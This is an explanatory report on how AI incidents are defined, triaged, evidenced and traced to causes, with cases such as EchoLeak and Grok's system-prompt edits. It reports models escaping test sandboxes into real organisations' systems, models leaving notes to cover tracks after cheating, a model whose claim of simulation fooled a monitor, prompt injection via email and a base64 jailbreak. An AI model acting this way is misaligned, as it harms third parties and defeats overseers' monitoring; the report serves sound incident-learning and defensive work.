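# Learning from AI incident reports: how incidents are investigated, classified, evaluated and fixed

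## What happens after an AI incident is reported

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists recent examples, including an AI tool that accidentally deleted all of a company's code and a $25.6 million scam carried out with the help of AI. Victims, users, employees and journalists can report such events to the company behind the product, to a regulator or to a public database.

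To prevent further incidents after one is reported, someone has to find out what happened and why, compare the event with others, judge whether it could happen again, and change something. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have developed procedures for these steps over decades. AI developers and regulators are still working out theirs, and the most widely used AI systems have features that make the older procedures hard to copy.

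### Incident, near miss and hazard

Which events people investigate depends first on what they count as an incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts only events that caused harm. Under its definition, set out in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an AI system's development, use or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: harm to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or damage to property, communities or the environment. These categories are broad. Health includes psychological harm, property includes financial loss, and a developer that trains a model on proprietary material may cause an incident before anyone has used the model. An event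 that could plausibly have led to one of these harms but did not is an "AI hazard", a category that explicitly includes near misses.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive that anyone can submit reports to, defines incidents differently. Its current guide, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system is implicated. Near harm means the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, but something outside the system stopped it.

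In one of the guide's examples, a fraudster uses AI to clone a voice, and a bank employee steps in just as the victim is about to transfer money. This qualifies as an incident for the database if someone has documented the chain of events and the intervention. Under the OECD definition it is a hazard, because the money never left the account (unless the victim's distress itself amounts to harm to health). The cloning tool and the fraudster's method are the same as in a case where the money is lost, but an investigator who studies only realised harm will not learn what the employee noticed.

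The OECD still records the foiled scam, because its news monitor collects hazards as well as incidents. Its labels are fairly loose, though. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models classify the news articles about each event, and the event gets the most common label among them. The distinction between incidents and hazards matters more where legal duties depend on it, as with the European Union's reporting rule for serious incidents, which does not cover near misses.

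Even the near-harm test usually excludes events that a built-in safeguard stopped. Atherton and McGregor would usually exclude a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, but would include one that a nearby worker had to unplug. Medical definitions can be wider. *Implementation of Incident Learning in the Safety and Quality Management of Radiotherapy* uses one that includes any harm avoided by chance or by timely intervention. Excluding events stopped by safeguards is practical for a public archive, which could not hold a record for every request that a chatbot's filter blocks. Inside a company it would be a mistake, because when the last safeguard repeatedly catches problems, all the earlier ones have missed them.

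Wei and Heim use "hazard" in a narrower sense, to mean a condition of the system that can lead to an incident once the system interacts with the outside world. The AI Incident Database calls such conditions "issues" and gives the example of altered street signs that fool image-recognition software, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited. Distinguishing these conditions from events is useful because an investigator can reconstruct a near miss, which happened on a certain day, but someone has to go looking for a hazard in the narrow sense.

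Safety specialists care about near misses mainly because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. According to *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, hospital reporting assumes that near misses and harmful incidents have the same causes, so people can learn how to prevent rare harmful incidents by studying the more frequent near misses. International aviation rules require near misses to be investigated on a no-blame principle, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026). It is unknown whether the hospital ratios hold for AI, and Wei and Heim apply them only conditionally.

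### The learning cycle

Accident researchers describe what should follow a report as a cycle. *Designing System Reforms* (Goode, Read and colleagues, 2016) divides it into five steps. The first is reporting, which includes the initial notice and any further investigation. The second is analysis, which covers both the causes and the design of measures to prevent a repeat. The organisation then decides which measures to adopt, implements them, and follows up by checking that they are in place and have had an effect. A failure at any step weakens the result. Wei and Heim divide the work a little differently, into investigation, classification and analysis, followed by developing, implementing and monitoring interventions. Classification deserves its own step because it is how an organisation discovers that similar incidents have happened before.

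*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a case in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser or a code runner, had remote access to a user's computer. The agent made changes that the user had not intended, and the computer became unusable. An investigator would start by recovering the user's instructions and the commands that the agent ran. They would then classify the event with others in which agents damaged property, and perhaps with those in which an agent had more access than its task needed. Next, they would analyse why the agent went beyond the task and why nothing stopped it. The intervention might be narrower permissions, or a request for confirmation before any change to the operating system. Monitoring would then be needed to check whether agents still break computers under the new rule, and whether users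 get tired of the confirmation requests and switch them off.

AI companies can borrow well-developed methods for investigating incidents from older industries, but the methods for acting on the findings are less developed. Goode and colleagues found plenty of research on how to investigate, but very little on how to turn a list of causes into a good preventive measure. Investigation manuals gave little guidance on this. Many organisations dealt with each cause separately, although a change to one part of a system affects the others. Staff interviewed for *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care* described investigation as an "industry" that left little time or money for acting on its results. In the English health system, *Closing investigations* found that rigid deadlines can push organisations to put finishing an investigation ahead of learning from it.

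After an AI incident, evaluation means judging whether the incident can recur and whether a fix works. AI researchers already use the word more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or potential impacts. Developers run many of these before release, but the results do not settle whether an incident can recur or a fix works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. A test built from an incident at least starts from a failure that occurred in use. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations set up routines for updating their evaluations with what they observe in the field, including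 near misses.

### How much of the cycle exists for AI

In 2025 Wei and Heim judged that the learning cycle was "not yet mature in AI". The field had no agreed taxonomies (fixed sets of categories for labelling incidents), investigation methods, or processes for evaluation and intervention. Ezell and colleagues point out that a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for "root cause analysis" of incidents, although the EU had not yet described how to conduct one or what information to base it on.

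*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a July 2026 survey by Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, reports that frameworks now exist for the separate functions of incident governance, but they define, classify, monitor and report incidents inconsistently. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, and nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. No system for monitoring near misses is widely adopted, although mature high-risk industries treat such monitoring as a formal part of detection. Analysis of incidents "remains nascent", according to the survey.

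Sidhu and colleagues are less worried about taxonomies than Wei and Heim. They think conflicting definitions cause friction because legal obligations depend on them, but that several taxonomies can usefully coexist because the cause of an incident and the harm it did are different questions. That seems right, and it makes the missing taxonomy the least worrying of the gaps. Reporting has also moved some way towards a common form. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers 29 criteria for describing an incident, and Sidhu and colleagues propose their own template. The later steps have had much less attention. The survey by Sidhu and colleagues has sections on definitions, taxonomies, monitoring, reporting and analysis, but none on choosing a fix or checking that it worked.

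### General-purpose models and the systems around them

Incidents involving general-purpose AI models are hard to investigate partly because of how the models work. These models can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing computer code or operating a computer, whereas older AI systems usually did one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that such a model learns from very large amounts of data, and that training stores the results as numerical "weights" in a network. Because nobody writes the model's behaviour down as instructions, investigators can't trace a failure in the model to a faulty line of code, as they might with ordinary software.

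The model is also only one part of the system a user interacts with. The developer is the organisation that trains the model (EU law uses the term "provider"). A deployer builds the model into a product or service, or runs it for users, and the same company is often both. Atherton and McGregor use "deployer" more broadly, in a way that would include the fraudster with the cloned voice. Before the user's first message, the model usually receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer or deployer, for instance that it is an assistant for a car dealership and should discuss nothing else. Scaffolding is the code around the model that passes it inputs, runs its tools and checks its outputs. Scaffolding can cause failures of its own. For example, Ezell and colleagues describe a coding agent that fails to correct a bug because it does not receive all the error messages.

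The main evidence about any one run is the transcript, which records inputs, written reasoning, actions and tool results. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses the wider term "log", which also covers details such as timestamps and error codes. The written reasoning, called the chain of thought, is what the model writes before it answers or acts. Investigators value it because, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes, intent often shows up there before any outward action. But it may not reflect what actually drove the behaviour. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which training that penalised models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the behaviour.

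### Four properties that strain the cycle

The same general-purpose model may run a tutoring app, a bank's help desk and a programming tool, each with its own system prompt, tools and users. Airlines that share an aircraft type, by contrast, all use it to fly. A single flaw in the model could appear as bad advice in one product and lost data in another, and nobody would file the two reports together. The AI Incident Database groups related events as "variants", but these must involve similar harms as well as the same system and similar causes, so this pair would not qualify. Sidhu and colleagues list counting the harm from one model across many deployments as an unsolved problem.

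The developer is usually the only party that can change the model, but it sees little of how each product uses the model. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see all the signs of trouble, which are scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of downstream applications. Consumers tend to complain to the company they deal with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If users of AI products behave the same way, most reports will go to deployers, who often cannot examine the model. The developer of an open-weight model may see nothing at all, because anyone can download the weights and run the model outside any monitored environment. The developer also cannot recall the model once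 it is released.

A model's behaviour is also probabilistic and depends on context. The same request can produce a harmless result on one run and a harmful one on the next. If a model fails once in every thousand runs of a task, an investigator who repeats the task a hundred times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, while a product that runs it a million times a day will produce about a thousand failures daily. Context can also hide a failure. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-support agent that gives accurate advice after looking up a customer's orders, but gives generic advice when a limit on the number of requests blocks the lookup. An investigator who re-runs the conversation when few requests are coming in will see the agent work correctly. Wei and Heim write that engineers can often patch security flaws, but that a probabilistic failure is harder to remove from the model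 itself.

Finally, AI systems change often, sometimes without any retraining. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its general-purpose models, and the model became excessively flattering. OpenAI was not sure of the cause, but thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to produce the problem. The following month, an edit to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator who knew only the model's name would have missed that cause. By the time a report arrives, the model, the prompt or the scaffolding may have changed again. If so, a re-run tests a different system from the one that failed. A later update made for some other reason can also undo a fix.

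## Collecting the evidence

Because an AI system may change soon after an incident, investigators depend on records from the time. They have to find those records before someone deletes them, and check whether the same thing happened elsewhere. No company can do this for every report it receives, so it first has to choose which ones to investigate.

### Triage

Triage means sorting reports by how much investigation they need. OpenAI, for example, outlines its process in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company learns of possible incidents through automated monitoring, employees, support tickets, reporting forms, regulators and the press. Staff decide whether an event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. Response teams then look for its root cause, scope and impact. A separate response plan describes how to rate severity.

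Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic model behaviour. In some, models had escaped from sandboxes (isolated test environments) or hijacked websites. Many cases came from testing, including tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm, so they would not count as incidents under the OECD definition.

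The total is so high partly because the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, according to Mills, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a long list. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an adversarial experiment where the task had no other solution. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 transcripts to examine. Most would show a model failing a test in a sealed environment, but one might show a model that had reached a real company's computers, and it can take a close reading to tell the difference.

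In September 2026 OpenAI announced a procedure for sorting such cases, which Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which usually involve third parties, take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership.

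These tracks sort cases by how much work remains before publication, not by how serious they are. A serious incident with obvious causes could be ready in a week, while a minor one with confusing records could take months. A company would need a separate severity rating to decide where to send its best investigators.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI companies have no common standard for triage, so two developers could treat the same report quite differently. Their guidelines recommend ranking alerts and merging duplicates to keep reviewers from being overwhelmed, but would forbid any automatic rule that hides severe alerts or new types of anomaly. Merging also needs care, because ten minor complaints from ten products may come from one flaw in the model. A reviewer who closes nine of them as duplicates should at least record how many there were.

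### Three kinds of record

After investigators select a case, Ezell and colleagues recommend collecting activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. They link this evidence to three types of cause. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information it had during the incident. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly (the term does not assume that the agent has a human-like mind).

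An activity log contains the inputs and outputs of every component of the agent. The model's written reasoning, responses and actions are the most informative parts, because they can point to any of the three types of cause. User prompts and outside material, such as web pages, mainly help identify contextual factors, like an ambiguous request or malicious instructions on a page. Scaffolding logs help identify system factors.

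Each component needs its own log. The coding agent in the previous section did not receive all the error messages. The model's log would show it moving on as if nothing were wrong, and an investigator might blame the model. The investigator would discover the missing messages only by comparing that log with those of the scaffolding and the code runner. Similarly, if a second model checks the first one's answers, the investigator needs the logs of both.

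System documentation covers the model's architecture, training, evaluations and safeguards, and mainly helps investigators identify system factors. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep a change log for each new version of the model, covering its training data, training methods and any changes to the scaffolding. Investigators can use the log to check whether a problem started with a particular update. Access to the model, along with settings such as the random seed, is mostly useful for re-running the incident.

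Information about an agent's tools helps to identify contextual factors, such as a tool that failed or one that gave the agent more access than its task required. The activity log contains much but not all of this information. For example, if an agent operates a web browser, its log may consist of screenshots, which won't show whether the user accepted a website's data collection policy in an earlier session.

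Ezell and colleagues separate what should go into the incident report from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it:

| Record | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or only the relevant parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers |
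| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Details of training and evaluation, change logs, and a secure way to examine the scaffolding code and the model |
| Tool information | Name and version, what the tool can do, what access it requires, what it collects about users | What the agent tried to do with the tool, what the tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

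The split exists because reports circulate more widely than logs, which can contain personal data and trade secrets. The exact version is perhaps the most valuable item in the middle column. It takes almost no effort to include, and without it nobody can tell whether complaints about two different products concern the same model.

Sidhu and colleagues also recommend keeping records about the organisation, such as who approved a change, which safeguards were supposed to be in place and how staff could escalate a concern. Without them, an investigator may learn that a deployer widened an agent's permissions but not why anyone thought that was safe. They also recommend storing logs so that any unauthorised change is detectable. This precaution is usually aimed at people, but it also makes sense for AI agents, which should not be able to edit the only record of what they did. Fried and Sabin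 describe OpenAI models leaving instructions for their future selves to cover their tracks after cheating.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it in 2025. Ezell and colleagues use the case to show how much an outsider can learn about an incident from public information.

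According to public advisories, an attacker could place a malicious request in an inbox that Copilot had access to, and the model would act on it. The scaffolding failed to filter out the malicious input and failed to stop confidential information from going to an untrusted party.

The advisories do not explain why this happened. The scaffolding's design is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Copilot lacked a suitable filter or had one that missed this email. It is also unclear what kinds of email would have worked. The model may have wrongly attributed the hidden instructions to the user, or it may have identified them as someone else's and followed them anyway.

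The answer to the last question affects the choice of fix. If the model confused the two sources, clearer labels on untrusted text might solve the problem. If it recognised that the instructions came from the untrusted text and still followed them, labels would do little, and the developer would probably have to change the model's training or limit what the assistant could send out.

To decide between these explanations, investigators would need logs of the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's chain of thought, although even that might not be enough. They would also need documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the patch to judge whether Microsoft had blocked one version of the attack or the whole class, and to estimate the remaining risk.

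EchoLeak is also unusually well documented, because specialists found the flaw and published a technical account of it. The public databases draw much of their material from news articles, which usually contain less detail.

### Searching for further cases

The weakness behind a reported incident may also have caused incidents that nobody reported. Investigators can look for these by searching stored transcripts. Anthropic did this in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

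Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on July 23, and by the next day staff had found three incidents in which a model entered a real organisation's systems during what was meant to be a simulated exercise. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed, so waiting for victims to report would not have uncovered those cases.

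But the first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. In a follow-up assessment, Anthropic explained that it had relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. Staff came across the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found a fourth incident, from January.

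Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

A search like this can miss cases at each stage. The first search failed at the earliest stage, deciding what to search, because that required knowing which runs had internet access. The incidents had happened because Anthropic was wrong about that. The first scan of the wider search could also miss relevant transcripts that contained no recognisable address. The scan looked for internet access, so it was not designed to find other kinds of harm, such as an agent deleting files on an internal network.

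The reviewing model can also make mistakes. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning, it found that they would have missed one of the known incidents. The model in that incident had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. These monitors were separate from the search, but any reviewer that reads a model's reasoning could make the same mistake. A second reviewer that looks only at the actions and tool results might help.

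The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring, but four is a small number. A search with a 70% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about a quarter of the time, assuming that the misses were independent. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them again is little evidence of how well the search would detect an incident that looked different.

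Reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts would not reliably show how many incidents the search missed either, because incidents are so rare. If reviewers read 3,000 of these transcripts and found no incidents, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in a thousand, or more than 470,000 missed incidents. A better check would be to plant altered copies of known incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

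Searches on this scale are also slow and expensive. OpenAI was examining 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026). It had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (Free Press Journal). *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reports that two months after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, the company was still trying to establish everything its agents had done. Few companies that build products on these models could afford a comparable search.

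### What people notice and monitors miss

Users and engineers detect many failures that automated systems miss. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services.

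Most of these were ordinary reliability problems, such as slow responses and failed deployments, so the figure does not measure how people discover AI harms in general. It may also be out of date, because nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service.

One reason for the gap probably still applies. Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, 14.5% involved invalid output, where the service returned no error but the answer was poor or a content filter had malfunctioned. A monitor that counts failed requests misses these cases. Users often reported them because they were reading the answers.

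About 11.0% of the generative AI incidents that monitors raised were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of those that people reported. But engineers had to transfer 14.3% of the human reports to a different team, compared with roughly 9% of the automated ones, partly because an automated alert usually identifies the service at fault. A reporting form could narrow that difference by filling in the product and model version automatically.

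### Missing and divided records

Even a well-chosen case may have no records left. Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Companies revise these retention periods, so an investigator has to check which ones applied on the date of the incident.

A 30-day retention period can easily be too short. Anthropic's fourth incident happened during a test run in January and came to light in August, when Anthropic still had the transcript. If the same thing had happened in a customer's product under a 30-day rule, the developer's copy would have been deleted by early March.

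Developers never store some customers' records. OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which the companies store no data by default unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in such cases. They suggest strict eligibility rules for these agreements, which could at least reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse.

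For everyone else, they recommend that companies keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if they need to investigate. They would also allow longer storage from the start in riskier settings, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account. This seems sensible, but storing logs for longer from the start only helps if companies can predict where incidents will happen, and an extension doesn't help if nobody notices an incident until the initial period is over.

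Storing logs for longer increases the risk to privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, finances and work, and a complete log contains all of it. Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting as little sensitive data as possible and replacing names with pseudonyms, but they note that attackers can sometimes recover the hidden information. They also acknowledge that collecting less makes it harder to trace what happened, and they list balancing privacy with traceability as an open problem. Legal uncertainty also discourages companies from keeping detailed records of incidents, since these might be used against them.

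The surviving records are often spread among several parties. Suppose a bank's AI help desk gives a customer's details to a stranger. The developer has the training records and perhaps the model's inputs and outputs. The bank has the scaffolding and the logs of its customer database. Only the people in the conversation know what they saw and what they did next. Ezell and colleagues found no dedicated, secure system for combining this evidence across organisations.

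A modest first step would be for deployers to send the developer a conversation ID with each complaint, so that the developer could find the right transcript without searching through other users' logs. OpenAI lets users include such an ID when they send feedback. Ezell and colleagues also suggest asking users for voluntary diagnostic reports, as many software packages already do, to collect information that only users have, such as their installed software or the permissions they gave an agent.

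## Tracing causes through the model, the product and its use

Logs and documents can show what an AI system did, but often not why. Investigators therefore list possible causes and work out what evidence each one would have left. The list matters because people rarely look for signs of a cause they haven't thought of.

An early step in tracing causes is to check whether the AI system was responsible at all. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, checked 253 reported incidents involving AI agents against the most detailed sources available, such as company postmortems. They corrected 76 of the records, usually because a number, a date or the model's name was wrong. Two others conflicted with their sources. In one, a headline said that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed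 human error.

### Looking past the last error

Aviation investigators have long had to decide how far back from an accident to look. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, cite estimates that human error plays some part in 70 to 80% of aviation accidents. They thought this explained very little, and compared it to telling patients that they are "sick" without looking for the illness. Their own system, known as HFACS, grew out of more than 300 US naval aviation accidents and sorts causes into four levels:

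- Unsafe acts are what the crew did wrong. They include errors, such as skipping a checklist item or misjudging altitude, and deliberate violations of rules.
- Preconditions are the circumstances that made those acts more likely, such as fatigue, illness, overconfidence or poor communication in the cockpit.
- Unsafe supervision includes poor training, bad planning, failure to correct a known problem, and rule-breaking by supervisors themselves.
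- Organisational influences include budgets, work schedules, procedures and the company's culture.

The levels come from the psychologist James Reason, who called unsafe acts "active failures" and the other three levels "latent failures". Latent failures can go unnoticed for weeks or longer before they contribute to an accident, so investigators easily miss them.

In 1972 an airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades while its crew tried to work out why an indicator light was off. The bulb had burnt out. Someone had accidentally disconnected the control that held the plane's altitude, and nobody was watching the instruments. An investigator who stopped at the unsafe act could only advise pilots to pay attention. At the next level of causes, the crew had not agreed that one of them would keep flying the plane while the others dealt with the light, which an airline can train crews to do. The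 investigator can then ask whether this airline had offered such training and, if it hadn't, whether the reason was money.

With AI, the equivalent of "pilot error" is an explanation like "the model hallucinated" or "the agent ignored its instructions". It may be accurate, but it doesn't identify what to change. Labels in incident catalogues often give only this kind of explanation. When a report names several causes, Wang and colleagues record the one closest to the agent's decision, so an agent that deletes the wrong database goes under "wrong target" even if its instructions were unclear. That keeps the labels consistent, but an investigator also needs to find the earlier causes.

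### A framework for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues adapted this approach to AI agents, grouping causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors are closest to the incident, as unsafe acts are in aviation, and they arise from the other two.

| Group | Category | Problems to look for |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback | False, poisoned or sensitive data; gaps in coverage; feedback that rewards the wrong thing, such as agreeing with users, or balances two goals badly |
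| | Learning methods | Training that makes the model memorise private data, forget something important, pursue the wrong goal or learn a skill that fails in new situations |
| | System prompt | Instructions that are too vague or accidentally encourage bad behaviour |
| | Scaffolding | Code that does not work as intended, or that does but is not good enough, such as a weak filter |
| Contextual factors | Task | Vague or conflicting instructions; too little time, money or computing power |
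| | Tools | Tools that are unavailable, faulty or insecure, that give more access than the task needs, or whose errors the agent cannot see |
| | Information | Information that is missing, out of reach, false or outdated; malicious text; sensitive data within the agent's reach |
| Cognitive errors | Observation | Overlooking relevant inputs, focusing on irrelevant ones, or having more to process than the model can handle |
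| | Understanding | Misinterpreting information, or drawing conclusions from too little of it or from wrong assumptions |
| | Decision-making | Misreading what the user wants, putting goals in the wrong order, losing track of them, or considering too few options |
| | Action execution | Failing to act, acting incorrectly, or not responding to error messages |

The four cognitive categories correspond to steps an agent repeats as it works. Ezell and colleagues illustrate them with a coding agent asked to add payments to a website. It might overlook an existing piece of code and plan to write it again (observation). It might not realise that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly (understanding). It might build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists (decision-making), or leave out the code that handles errors (action execution).

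These terms describe behaviour, not a mind, so "the agent failed to notice the warning" should mean only that the warning was in the agent's input and its later actions took no account of it. The categories still help investigators spot patterns. For example, some models refuse a malicious request in plain English but comply when it is written in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. Ezell and colleagues class this as a failure of understanding, and compare it with models that can do a task in English but not in other languages. An investigator who sees the connection might test other unusual ways of writing the request.

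Some causes fit more than one group. For example, the reward a developer uses in training is part of the system, but it also defines the agent's task. Ezell and colleagues advise putting such a cause in whichever group best helps people find a fix.

A bigger problem is that the framework has no real equivalent of HFACS's top two levels. An investigator could fill in the whole table without asking who approved the agent's permissions or whether the company had ignored earlier warnings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, uses the same three groups but adds some of these questions. It would have investigators check whether human oversight worked, whether staff had a way to escalate problems, and what the product's design led users to believe about the agent's abilities.

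The table also doesn't show which causes are most likely. Of the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues analysed, 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products, and 76 of those used prompt injection, in which malicious text in a web page or email takes over an agent. But of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, only two involved prompt injection and 62 had no attacker. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23) and taking drastic actions without a suitable check or limit (21). Successful attackers try not to be noticed, so the real share of attacks is probably higher. Still, someone investigating a deleted database should probably check the agent's credentials and file paths before searching for hidden instructions.

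### Grok and South Africa

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" when people on the social network X asked it about baseball, video games and other unrelated subjects. *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's…* (Associated Press, 2025) describes how Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist outside the company, formed a hypothesis about the cause. She sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about South Africa. Chatbots usually vary their wording, but Grok's replies kept making nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that someone had given it a specific instruction. The sudden start also suggested a recent change, because a bias from training would probably have appeared earlier and less uniformly.

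xAI confirmed this almost two days after the change. At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, an employee had edited the system prompt to direct Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", getting round the company's code review. The statement did not quote the instruction, so parts of the following breakdown are inference.

| Factor | What went wrong | Who could have fixed it |
|---|---|---|
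| System prompt | It called for a specific response on a political topic | Staff responsible for the prompt, by removing the instruction |
| Scaffolding | Nothing stopped replies that had little to do with the question | The product's engineers, by checking replies before Grok posted them |
| Task | The instruction competed with users' questions | Whoever wrote the prompt, by limiting when the instruction applied |
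| Decision-making | The model followed the instruction where it was irrelevant | The model's trainers, by training it to handle such conflicts better |
| Organisation (not in the framework) | One employee could change a public product without review | xAI's managers, by restricting who could edit the prompt |

xAI both trained the model and ran the product, so it could have made all of these changes. If another company had built the bot on xAI's model, xAI could have changed only the model's decision-making, and the rest would have been up to the deployer. Users could have done very little in either case.

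Removing the instruction ended the incident within a day but did not address the last row of the table. xAI promised to address that by publishing Grok's system prompts and adding checks so that employees could not edit them without review. Another employee had already changed Grok's instructions in February 2025, telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that this employee had not asked anyone for confirmation and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change. The review process had therefore failed once before May, and an investigator using HFACS would ask whether xAI had failed to correct a known problem.

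In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update to other code had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. The checks xAI promised in May covered employees' edits to the prompt, but this change reached Grok by another route. After experimenting with the instructions, xAI blamed three passages, including one that told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

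Musk gave a different explanation. Maginative quotes him as saying he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The two accounts are compatible, because an instruction to match the tone of a conversation does more damage if the model has learned to produce hate speech. But they lead to different fixes, since xAI could delete three passages immediately, while Musk was counting on the next version of the model.

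### Combining causes in a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that shows how causes combine, which a list of causes does not. It starts from the harm and works backwards to the events that could have produced it. The analyst joins events with an "AND" gate if all of them must happen, or an "OR" gate if any one would be enough. *Training health care professionals in root cause analysis* lists fault trees among the tools that hospital investigators use, along with the "Five Whys", in which they repeatedly ask "why?" about each answer.

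Suppose that an agent reads web pages for its users and can send files. In this example, all the numbers are invented. Malicious text reaches the agent in 1% of tasks. When it does, the model complies with it 20% of the time. A filter should catch the resulting action, but misses 10% of them. Finally, the agent's permissions allow the harmful action in half of the remaining cases. All four things have to happen, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities:

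0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0001

This is one harmful event in every 10,000 tasks. A product that handles a million tasks a day would have about 100 of them daily.

Multiplying is only valid if each number is the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have already happened. The filter's 10% must therefore be its miss rate in the cases where the model complied. Suppose instead that the filter runs on the same model as the agent. Text that fools one will often fool the other, so the filter might miss 80% of those cases:

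0.01 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.0008

The risk is now eight times as high, or one in 1,250 tasks, although the diagram looks exactly the same.

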